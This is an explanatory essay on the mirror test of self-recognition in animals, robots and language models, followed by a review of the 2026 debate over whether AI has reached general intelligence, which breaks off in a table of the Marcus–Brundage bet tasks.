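The psychologist Gordon Gallup thought of the mirror test while shaving as a graduate student, according to Quanta Magazine's *A ‘Self-Aware’ Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018). He tried it on four chimpanzees after taking a job at Tulane University. Gallup's *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977) describes them as wild-born and not yet adolescent. Each spent ten days alone with a full-length mirror, in a small cage in an otherwise empty room.

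At first the chimpanzees bobbed, called and made threats, as they would at a stranger. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to look at themselves. They groomed parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see, picked food from their teeth, blew bubbles and pulled faces. Gallup was convinced that they recognised themselves, but he expected other scientists to want stricter evidence than his impressions.

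He therefore anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted red dye on the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell, and he had checked on his own skin that he couldn't feel it. When the animals had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks without a mirror. Then he brought the mirror back, and they touched the marks more than 25 times as often. Some looked at their fingers afterwards or smelled them, although the dye had long since dried. "It didn't require any statistics", he recalls in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*

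Gallup also anaesthetised and marked some chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, so the others must have learned something during their ten days. He then tested three species of macaque monkey. Even after up to three weeks with a mirror, none of them used it to inspect themselves or the marks. He later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, with the same result.

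In 1994 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that the chimpanzees might have touched their faces more in the second count because the anaesthetic was wearing off and they were moving more. But the animals that had never seen a mirror had also been under anaesthetic, and they didn't touch the marks. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito add in *The Mirror Test* that other researchers had animals pass the test after waiting a full day, or without an anaesthetic at all. In a 1997 experiment, chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow and ear far more than the unmarked ones. Their interest was greatest as soon as the mirror appeared, whereas it should have grown gradually if they had only been waking up.

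### Four claims about a pass

Gallup thus had good evidence that chimpanzees can use a mirror to find a mark. He concluded much more than that, and his reasoning runs through four claims:

1. The animal uses the reflection to guide its hand to the mark.
2. It has a model of its own body, and takes the reflection to be an image of that body.
3. It is self-aware, which Gallup defines as being able to become the object of its own attention.
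4. It has a rare kind of intellect, which includes the ability to work out what others are thinking.

An animal can use a reflection without having a model of its own body. Monkeys that see a person or a piece of food in a mirror can learn to turn round and look for the real thing, yet they don't recognise themselves. Touching a mark on its own face is better evidence that an animal has such a model, because it has to connect a place in the mirror with a place on its body. But the connection may be fairly simple. The animal might notice that the reflection moves exactly when it does, and use that match to guide its hand.

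It is more doubtful that recognising its own body shows that an animal has a sense of self. Gallup and colleagues argue that an animal could not identify itself in a mirror without already having one. The psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes two kinds of self-awareness, as Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) explain in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*. Public self-awareness concerns what others can observe, such as one's appearance and movements, while private self-awareness concerns one's emotions, goals and other mental states. An animal could match a reflection to its body with only the public kind. In *You are not the person you see in the mirror*, the philosopher Marina Zilbergerts similarly objects that recognising one's body is different from being aware of oneself as a subject with an inner life.

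Gallup and colleagues cite patients with damage to the frontal cortex, who have trouble recognising their own faces, evaluating themselves and remembering their own lives. This suggests that self-recognition and self-awareness are connected, but damage to one part of the brain can easily disrupt two abilities that don't depend on each other. And a self-aware person can plainly fail the mirror test, as a woman blind from birth would, though nobody doubts that she is self-aware.

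Gallup argues that an animal that knows its own mind can use it as a model of others. You may hold a door open for someone carrying a large box, for example, because you have been in that position and know what the person wants. If so, animals that fail the mirror test should also be bad at understanding what others know or want, and Gallup and colleagues report that this is true of monkeys. Children aged 18 to 24 months who recognise themselves in a mirror are also more likely to comfort a mother who pretends to be upset. But children learn many things at that age, and these two abilities could appear together without either causing the other. The evidence from autistic children is also mixed. Gallup and colleagues describe them as having difficulty inferring what people think, and as many as 30% don't recognise themselves in a mirror, but most do.

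Even if self-awareness did bring an understanding of other minds, that would be one ability among many. Legg and Hutter, Chollet and Wang all define intelligence without mentioning self-awareness. A machine could achieve its goals, learn efficiently or adapt to scarce resources without being able to recognise itself, and an animal that can recognise itself might be poor at nearly everything else.

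### When a failure proves little

Within a species that passes, many individuals fail. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, compiled these pass rates, some of which other researchers dispute:

| Species | Number tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | About 40% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Gorilla | 15 | About 30% |
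| Asian elephant | 3 | One of the three |
| Magpie | 5 | Two of the five |
| Dolphin | 4 | All |
| Cleaner wrasse (a fish) | 18 | 17 of the 18 |

If failing the mirror test showed a lack of self-awareness, most chimpanzees would lack it. Testing only a few animals can also make it look as though a whole species fails. If 40% of a species can be expected to pass, the chance that the first three animals all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance is 8% with five animals and below 1% with ten.

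Gorillas failed in most of the early studies. Suarez and Gallup, in *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (1981), used a control to check that their gorillas were interested in marks and willing to touch them. In such controls, an experimenter also marks a place the animal can see directly, such as its wrist. The gorillas still failed to find the marks visible only in the mirror. But Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed. One explanation is that gorillas normally avoid looking each other in the face, so they don't look carefully at a reflection either, and Koko had never learned this avoidance. Gallup and colleagues reply that animals still don't inspect themselves when experimenters angle two mirrors to make eye contact impossible. They prefer the hypothesis that a human upbringing developed an ability in Koko that gorillas usually lack.

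Upbringing affects chimpanzees' results too. In 1971 Gallup and three colleagues compared wild-born chimpanzees with others that had grown up in isolation. The wild-born animals touched their marks 13.5 times as often. In a related experiment, two of three isolated chimpanzees that had failed the test then lived together for three months and began to show signs of recognising themselves. The third, which was left alone, did not. These failures may well have been genuine, but they don't show that chimpanzees as a species can't recognise themselves.

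Animals sometimes fail the test because of the apparatus. Asian elephants failed when researchers gave them a small mirror outside their enclosure. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss used an eight-foot-square mirror that the elephants could look behind and beneath, and one of the three elephants passed. Plotnik also told Quanta Magazine that elephants like being dirty and may not care about a mark.

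Dogs usually ignore mirrors but care a great deal about smells, so the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz gave them samples of their own urine, some with another scent added as a "mark". The dogs spent longer on the altered samples than on their own unaltered urine or the added scent alone, so the novelty of the scent can't be the whole explanation. Whether the dogs recognised themselves is less clear. A dog might be curious about a familiar smell that has changed without thinking of it as its own and, unlike the chimpanzees, it doesn't have to find a mark on its body. Reiss told Quanta Magazine that the study doesn't prove self-recognition but is a good place to start.

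Children are a useful check on the test because we can find out what they know about themselves in other ways. Beulah Amsterdam, who devised her own version of the test at about the same time as Gallup, put rouge on toddlers' noses. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (Kohda, Hotta and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 65% of children pass by 18 months and most by the age of two. But these figures come mainly from Western countries. In 2011 the psychologist Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only two of 82 Kenyan children, aged between eighteen months and six years, touched or removed the mark. Six-year-olds can talk about themselves at length, so the test must have missed some of what the older children knew about themselves. The children may have been unsure whether they were allowed to remove a mark that an adult had put there.

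### Pigeons and macaques

Passes can mislead too. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner separately trained three pigeons to peck at dots on visible parts of their bodies and to use a mirror to find where a dot had briefly flashed on a wall. Each pigeon then wore a bib that hid a dot on its breast from direct view. With a mirror in front of it, the pigeon pecked towards the dot.

The experimenters wanted to show that one can explain such behaviour without mentioning a self. Epstein (1986), in *Self Concept and Other Daemons*, argued that people pick up "self" behaviour haphazardly over several years, which makes its causes hard to trace, but that an objective account is often still possible.

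Gallup and colleagues compare the training to teaching people the answers to an IQ test, which would raise their scores but reveal nothing about their abilities. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal (2019) compares it to teaching a monkey to type "to be or not to be". Both comparisons are a little unfair, because the pigeons had practised the two halves of the task but not the whole. Gallup and colleagues make a better objection when they point out that the pigeons never used the mirror for anything else. A bird that recognised itself should have started preening in front of it, as the chimpanzees groomed themselves before anyone marked them. Other researchers also failed to reproduce the result.

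Rhesus macaques are a harder case. In one experiment, researchers restrained the monkeys in front of a mirror, shone an irritating laser on their faces, and rewarded them with food for touching the spot. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched marks on their faces that they could see but not feel. They also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys, which makes the result look like a trained habit. But unlike the pigeons, they also began to inspect themselves in the mirror. The training may have given them a crude version of an ability that chimpanzees acquire on their own.

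### The cleaner wrasse

The most awkward passes come from the cleaner wrasse, a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Masanori Kohda, a biologist in Osaka, first tried the test on another fish, a cichlid, which failed.

For their 2019 study, Kohda and colleagues put ten wild-caught wrasses in tanks with mirrors. Seven attacked their reflections, but the fighting stopped within a week. In the meantime they did odd things in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down, which they never did in front of another fish. The researchers then injected a small brown mark under the skin of eight fish, four of them on the throat. Wrasses have no hands, but fish often scrape themselves on rocks or sand to remove parasites. Three of the four with throat marks scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None did so before the marking, after an injection of transparent gel, or with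 the brown mark but no mirror. The researchers ignored face scraping, because some fish had done it before they had a coloured mark.

Gallup told Buehler (2019), in *This tiny fish can recognize itself in a mirror. Is it self-aware?*, that the wrasse might mistake its reflection for another fish with a parasite and scrape its own throat to alert that fish. Kohda answered that this didn't explain why the fish returned to the mirror after scraping, as if to check the result. De Waal worried that an injection may irritate the skin slightly, since macaques do better when they can feel a mark as well as see it.

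The 2022 experiments dealt with most of these objections. All fourteen new fish passed. To test de Waal's explanation, Kohda and colleagues injected some fish with marks about three millimetres deep, which probably did irritate them. These fish scraped just as often without a mirror, unlike the fish with normal marks. To test Gallup's explanation, the researchers put pairs of marked fish on either side of a glass divider. None of the six fish scraped its throat when it saw its neighbour's mark, so scraping doesn't appear to be a signal to others. Six other fish didn't resume their attacks when the researchers moved the mirror to the other end of the tank, although macaques that had grown used to a mirror resumed theirs when it was moved.

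Blue and green marks had no effect on any of the six fish that received them. Gallup had complained in Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* that a brown mark exploits the wrasse's inborn preoccupation with parasites. The result confirms that the fish react only to marks that look like parasites. But that preoccupation doesn't explain why they scrape their own throats instead of biting the mirror, since they bite parasites on other fish. The blue and green marks also show how the test can produce a false negative. If Kohda and colleagues had chosen one of those colours, the wrasse would have been counted among the many species that fail.

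In 2023 the group replaced the mirror with photographs. A photograph doesn't move, so a fish can't identify itself by matching movements. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, a review, describes how wrasses that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of both themselves and strangers. After passing the mirror test, they left their own pictures alone but still attacked the strangers. With composite pictures, whether they attacked depended only on the face. They also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on it, but not after seeing a marked stranger. Getting used to the fish in the mirror might explain why they stopped attacking their own pictures, but it doesn't explain why they scraped their throats.

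The newest experiment is Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues' *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025). They marked nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror, and six scraped their throats within two hours of seeing one. Sogawa and colleagues argue that learning by association would take longer, so the fish must already have had a sense of self. But two hours is quite a long time to learn how a reflection moves, especially for an animal that can see in almost every direction. In 2022 the same laboratory had found that five of nine fish with no mirror experience scraped, and expected sceptics to treat this as evidence against self-recognition, because Gallup's chimpanzees with no mirror experience had failed. Gallup tested only two such chimpanzees, for half an hour, so neither reading has much support.

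Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, still held that only some great apes and humans had passed the test convincingly. They want a reasonable number of animals to pass, ideally in several laboratories, and further experiments to rule out other explanations. The wrasse now does well on the number of animals and the further experiments. By November 2025 the Osaka group had reported that 37 of 38 fish passed when they had a brown mark and constant access to a large mirror. But these experiments all come from that group, and the most useful next result would be a replication by another laboratory.

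The group has also changed its mind about what a pass means. In 2019 Kohda and colleagues concluded that the wrasse passes, but didn't take this as evidence that it is self-aware. After the photographs, they argued that the fish has a mental image of its own face and therefore private self-awareness. It is reasonable to infer the mental image, but the image doesn't imply private self-awareness. A face is part of an animal's appearance, which Morin's definition treats as part of public self-awareness, and a fish could remember its face without being aware of its emotions or goals.

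### Present or absent, or a matter of degree

Gallup told Quanta Magazine that a species either shows self-awareness or doesn't, and that most don't. De Waal calls this the "Big Bang" theory, because on this view the trait appears out of nowhere in a handful of species. He thinks self-awareness develops in layers, like an onion, and that every animal has some of it. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will bear its weight. In his view, the great apes have the most, and macaques and perhaps cleaner wrasses are somewhere in between.

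His best evidence comes from animals that fail the mirror test. Capuchin monkeys fail it, but they don't mistake their reflection for a stranger. When de Waal and his colleagues tested them, females made about 38 times as much eye contact with a mirror as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much. The difference appeared from the first exposure. Robins, by contrast, will attack a window pane again and again, yet a pass-or-fail test puts them in the same category as capuchins.

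Gallup's 1977 account is less rigid than his later remarks. He allowed that animals might have different degrees of self-awareness, with self-recognition appearing only above a high threshold, and that easier tests might one day find some self-awareness in monkeys. In a footnote, he added that his technique was designed to detect self-recognition, not to measure how much of it an animal has.

Suppose that self-awareness could be scored, that an animal needs 10 to pass, and that scores within each species have a standard deviation of 1. If the averages of three species are 9, 7 and 2, about 16% of the first species will pass, about 0.1% of the second, and practically none of the third. An experimenter who tests ten of each will probably see a pass or two from the first species and none from the others. The first will seem to have something the other two lack, although the second is much closer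 to the first than to the third. De Waal's theory therefore predicts the sharp division between apes and monkeys just as well as Gallup's does.

Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary reject both. They object that no sensible scale of brain size or way of life puts the wrasse and the magpie above the raven and the parrot. They suspect that most failures are false negatives, and that self-awareness goes back to an early ancestor of all modern vertebrates. In their view, any animal that can use a mirror to find hidden food has recognised itself, even if it ignores a mark on its body. But they admit that marmosets are a problem for this view. These monkeys learned to find food with a mirror, yet when experimenters dabbed chocolate on their heads, they tried to lick it off the glass.

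### A robot that passes

A robot can pass the mirror test with very little equipment. In Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012), the roboticist Alan Winfield imagines one with a camera and a stored picture of itself. A program compares the camera image with the picture and, if they match, turns on a light to indicate "that's me!". Winfield asks whether this makes the robot self-aware, and concludes that nobody can tell from the light alone. People have to examine the mechanism that produced it, as with Block's lookup table.

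Because the robot compares what it sees with a stored picture, it would also turn on its light for a photograph of itself or for another robot of the same model. An engineer could fix this by having the robot wave an arm and check whether the image waves at the same moment. A second program could compare the image with the stored picture to find a sticker on the robot's head. Each addition would answer one objection, but the robot would still have no use for what it found.

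Winfield allows that machines can have some self-awareness. His minimal definition is that a system monitors some internal property and reacts appropriately when it changes, like a robot that goes to recharge when its battery is low. A more advanced robot would have a simulation of itself in which it could test an action before risking it, which would make it safer whether or not it could pass a mirror test. He concludes that self-awareness, like intelligence, isn't one thing that animals and robots have more or less of, so no single test can measure it.

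In *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls media reports from about ten years earlier announcing that a robot "Passes Mirror Test, Is Therefore Self-Aware". He doesn't think it's silly to define self-awareness as recognising oneself in a mirror, but most people never hear about the definition. They read that a robot is self-aware and assume it has whatever they already meant by the word.

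Ng fears the same could happen to AGI. He thinks most people take it to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and that the easiest way to achieve it may be to redefine the term. He accepts that a careful, widely agreed definition could help the field by setting a clear milestone. He warns about lowering a standard, but people can also raise one to exclude an unwelcome candidate. Kohda and colleagues complained of this in 2019, when they asked why scraping should count as self-directed behaviour in a dolphin but not in a fish.

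### Language models and their own words

Language models have no face to recognise, so a mirror test for them can use text instead. In the simplest version, a model reads two answers to a question, one of which it wrote in an earlier session, and has to pick its own. A model that guessed would be right half the time. It would get 60 or more out of 100 pairs right only about 3% of the time, so a score of 60 would be fairly good evidence that the model was using some difference between the texts.

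The published results conflict. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models clearly better than chance. In the same year, Tim Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. The models they tested tended to choose the answer they judged best, whoever had written it. In October 2025, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues tested ten models and found that they rarely beat chance. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and the models tended to attribute texts to the GPT and Claude families. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

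Both habits can look like self-recognition. A strong model that always picks the better answer will often pick its own. A GPT model that attributes everything to GPT will correctly identify all its own texts but misattribute everyone else's. Testers therefore have to match the texts for quality, and report how often a model wrongly attributes other writers' work to itself as well as how often it recognises its own. It also helps to ask a different model which text the first one wrote. If the second model does equally well, the test has shown that the first can recognise style, but not that it has any special knowledge of itself.

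Screenshots bring the test closer to a mirror. In 2024 the entrepreneur Josh Whiton showed chatbots a picture of the conversation they were having, and reported that most of them came to identify the chatbot in it as themselves. But such a picture may contain the product's name, and it repeats words already in the model's context. Matching the picture to the context is easier than finding a mark on one's face. A stricter version would mix in screenshots of other conversations with the same chatbot, or alter a sentence in one of the model's replies, as the equivalent of the mark, and test whether the model detected the change without a hint.

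The analogy still fails in two ways. First, a chimpanzee has one body, which carries the mark, but thousands of copies of a language model can run at once and write in much the same style. A model that recognises its style has therefore not distinguished itself from its copies. It isn't obvious whether it should, because people could reasonably take the "self" to be the trained network, one conversation or the character the developers gave it. Second, Gallup's chimpanzees didn't know what he hoped to see, whereas a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the mirror test and of what a self-aware creature would be expected to do.

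According to Zilbergerts, many AI researchers define a self-aware system as one that contains a model of itself and can access and report information from that model. She considers this definition more demanding than the mirror test. It is also easier to test in a machine than in a fish, because developers can change something inside the system and check whether its reports about itself change accordingly.

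### What a pass is worth

How strongly a pass indicates self-recognition depends on how likely an animal without it would be to pass. Suppose that 40% of animals with self-recognition pass the mirror test, roughly the rate for chimpanzees, and that 1% of animals without it pass by accident. A pass is then 40 times as likely with the ability as without it, so it should raise even odds to 40 to 1. A failure is 60% likely with the ability and 99% likely without it, so it should lower even odds only to about 0.6 to 1. These figures are illustrative, but a pass is stronger evidence than a failure on any test that many capable animals fail.

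The same calculation gives a different answer for a robot built to pass the test. The robot will pass whether or not it is self-aware, so its passing is not evidence either way. The trained pigeons are close to this case, and so is a language model that has learned the expected answers.

It can also settle part of the disagreement about fish. Kohda and colleagues called it untenable to interpret the same result differently in different species. They are right that the strength of the evidence should not depend on whether people like the animal, but people may start with different odds. Someone who thought the odds of self-recognition in a wrasse were 1 to 1,000 should raise them to 1 to 25 after a pass, and can reasonably remain doubtful. The doubter has to justify the starting odds by something other than the fact that the animal is a fish, and has to revise the odds again when the next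 experiment succeeds.

Further tests help most when no single shortcut would let an animal pass them all. Repeating the test with fourteen more brown-marked wrasses makes a chance result very unlikely, but all fourteen could pass if wrasses react to brown spots for some reason unrelated to self-recognition. The tests with the glass divider and the photographs are more informative because they remove cues that such fish might have relied on.

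Several pass-or-fail tests of differing difficulty can also give evidence of degree. For mirrors, a plausible order from easiest to hardest is to stop treating the reflection as a stranger, use it to find food, inspect one's own body, and find a mark. If nearly every animal that passes a harder test also passes the easier ones, a single ability that comes in degrees is a good explanation, and the number of tests passed is a rough measure of it. Capuchins and marmosets fit this pattern so far. The pigeons don't, because they found the mark but never inspected themselves. Winfield's robot turns on its light in front of the mirror, but it couldn't use the mirror to look for a dent in its back.

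## Whether AGI has already arrived

The best-known argument that AGI already exists also relies mainly on a series of increasingly difficult tests. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, concluded that current large language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. If they are right, "AGI" names something people have already built rather than a goal of research.

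They were not the first to make this claim. Musser recalls that Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, citing language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The Nature article adds an argument about how anyone could know whether AGI has arrived.

### An inference from behaviour

The argument runs as follows:

1. People have general intelligence.
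2. We recognise it in other people from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
3. Current language models behave at least as impressively as people we consider generally intelligent.
4. Whatever these models still lack is not necessary for general intelligence.
5. So, by the standard we apply to people, current models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This requires breadth, which a pocket calculator lacks, and strong performance in each domain.

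They assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. LeCun, who thinks people are specialists, would object. Even if he is right, the rest of the argument would still show that models are specialists of roughly the human kind, which would be remarkable.

They divide their evidence for the third premise into three tiers. According to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, the lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February they judged that the best models had reached the first two. They didn't require the third, because so few people reach it. Claude's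 proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later is a good candidate for the third tier, at least in mathematics.

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too unclear to discuss. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also at UC San Diego, reported that judges had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, which means they were right 27% of the time.

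A perfect imitation would have scored 50%, because the judges could only have guessed. GPT-4.5's score of 73% means the judges were looking for the wrong signs, not that it is more human than people are. The experimenters had also told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, and the conversations lasted only five minutes. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled the judges 23% of the time. Passing the Turing test is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence by itself, which is a good reason to put the test in the lowest tier.

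The expert tier is much better evidence, but it mostly consists of difficult problems with clear answers, so it is weaker evidence of ability on long, ordinary tasks, such as running an office for a month. Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-5 at only 57% of the way to AGI, partly because it could not store new memories. The two groups could agree about nearly everything GPT-5 can do and disagree only about whether AGI requires the abilities it lacks.

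### Bodies, goals and learning

Chen and colleagues say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. They also answer ten objections, several by pointing to someone who is plainly intelligent without the feature AI is said to lack.

They respond to the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and by arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story found this puzzling, because their article defines general intelligence by what humans can do but calls it biased to require something that humans do with their bodies. The word "cognitive" in the definition partly resolves this, since it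 excludes purely physical skills. Another commenter, Will Conner, pointed out that Hawking did have a body. Perhaps a mind needs one to develop, even if it can later manage with little movement. But language models developed without bodies, so anyone who holds this view has to identify some cognitive task that the models can't do as a result.

Models also don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which was supposed to answer accurately, but only when asked. Conner replied that a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues hardly argue against this. The oracle does show that a system can be intelligent without taking the initiative. But deciding what to work on is a cognitive task, and an important one in many jobs. An oracle that couldn't do it might be extremely intelligent and still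 fall short of doing "almost all" the tasks a person can do.

The objection about learning is harder to answer. Children learn words from a few examples, but a language model needs vast amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need about 250,000 years to read that much. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who reached it in a year.

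This is true of chess skill, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent. The example works only if intelligence is a matter of skill, which is the point in dispute. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, sides with Chollet. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to devour the whole internet. But a trained model can learn quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did when it solved the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. Whether models are slow learners depends on whether one counts their training as learning or as something more like evolution, which also took a very long time to prepare people to learn.

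Chen and colleagues excuse invented facts, or "hallucinations", because people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but one commenter on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge is weak, and that she would probably make her mistakes there. If a model's mistakes are harder to predict than a person's, the model will be harder to rely on, even if it makes no more mistakes.

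Answering these objections wouldn't explain how the models work. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that nobody understands why the attempt to build such capable systems succeeded. Even if AGI has arrived, researchers who want the theory of intelligence that classical AI was supposed to provide still have to develop it.

### Imitation and the real thing

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objected that the argument assumes what it should prove. He considers the definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually taken to be those that require intelligence. He also considers it too broad, because a definition based on performance can't be used to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to distinguish gold from pyrite.

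Feser thinks a definition should state what makes a thing what it is. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, and people are likewise good at mathematics and science because they have intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

Chen and colleagues could easily answer the charge of circularity by listing the tasks. The gold example partly supports them. Long before anyone knew about atoms, miners could tell gold from pyrite with a hammer, because gold flattens and pyrite shatters. The miners were testing how the material behaved, and the way to correct a misleading test was to use a better one.

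Feser argues that a better test won't help, because a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning, and so can only simulate intelligence. He compares this to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however convincing it looks, because magicians use sleight of hand. On his view, more data or better algorithms would give "a more convincing simulation".

But a neuron also responds only to physical signals. If thinking takes place entirely in the brain, Feser's reasoning would rule out human understanding as well. He can avoid this because he defends the traditional view that the intellect is immaterial. Readers who don't share that view need some other reason to think that brains can grasp meanings and artificial networks can't.

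What is being simulated also matters. A simulation of addition gives the correct sum, whereas a simulation of a storm produces no rain. If reasoning is like addition, a sufficiently good simulation of reasoning is reasoning. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real proof, whatever one thinks of the process that produced it. Feser could accept this and still deny that Claude understood the proof. His disagreement with Chen and colleagues is therefore about the nature of thought, and they could agree on every prediction about what models will do.

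Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacked the inference itself on Daily Nous. He argues that shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely if they know that somebody has been making convincing artificial fruit. Similarly, a conversation is good evidence that a person is intelligent because we know the person has a human brain and isn't cheating, but we know something quite different about a computer. Maudlin denies that taking this difference into account is a bias, and he is right, because the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another.

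The evidence weakens more for some behaviours than for others. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so fluent conversation is fairly weak evidence of anything beyond that training. A solution to a previously unsolved problem is much stronger evidence, because the model could not have copied it. Maudlin also cites the lookup table that Block used against the Turing test, and describes language models as further proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers. But the table is unintelligent by design, and Maudlin's disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about whether language models are unintelligent too.

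### General intelligence and AGI

The blog post *Turing cycles* accepts that AI can do many of the clever things people do, but objects that the Nature article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence" and associate it with science-fiction robots like C-3PO and Commander Data. Readers who are told that AGI has arrived may believe much more than the article argues. Ng worries about redefining AGI for the same reason.

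If "artificial general intelligence" just means general intelligence that is artificial, there is no slip. But a compound name doesn't always mean what its parts mean together. For example, a crow is a black bird but not a blackbird. In popular use, "AGI" has acquired associations that "general intelligence" lacks. These were not part of its original meaning, since Goertzel and Gubrud both used the term without requiring a machine to be conscious or to resemble a person.

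The post also argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities, so the answer to the article's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise reject a single scale from simple machines through people to superintelligence. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. That makes it misleading to call any particular model "human-level", even if it is fair to call it "general".

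### GPT-6 Astra

The claim reached a far larger audience in September. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI but that they could decide for themselves. The article adds that OpenAI's official announcements didn't use the term.

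Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said people at OpenAI had once expected a moment everybody would recognise. He thought one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next) would cross most people's threshold. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require continuous learning, Brockman replied that the method was a detail. A system might store memories in its network or write them in a scratchpad, as long as it could learn and adapt. On that view, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would matter less if a model could take good notes.

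On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to TechSpot (2026), it was his second such declaration of the year, after one about the popularity of AI agents. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. NVIDIA had supplied the chips for training Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest doesn't show that he is wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

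Neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a test, so the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. One of those designed for robots, usually attributed to Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, is to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. For this test and the Turing test, the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

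Astra's results were uneven on the benchmarks that OpenAI did report. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra formalised and verified it. The solution is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it can't count as evidence that Astra, as a single system, is generally intelligent.

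The Society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first objection is an odd argument against human-level AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would presumably qualify.

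### Ten tasks

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, responded to Huang by pointing to his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they made it. The two agreed on ten tasks in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000.

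| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, understanding its plot and jokes; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
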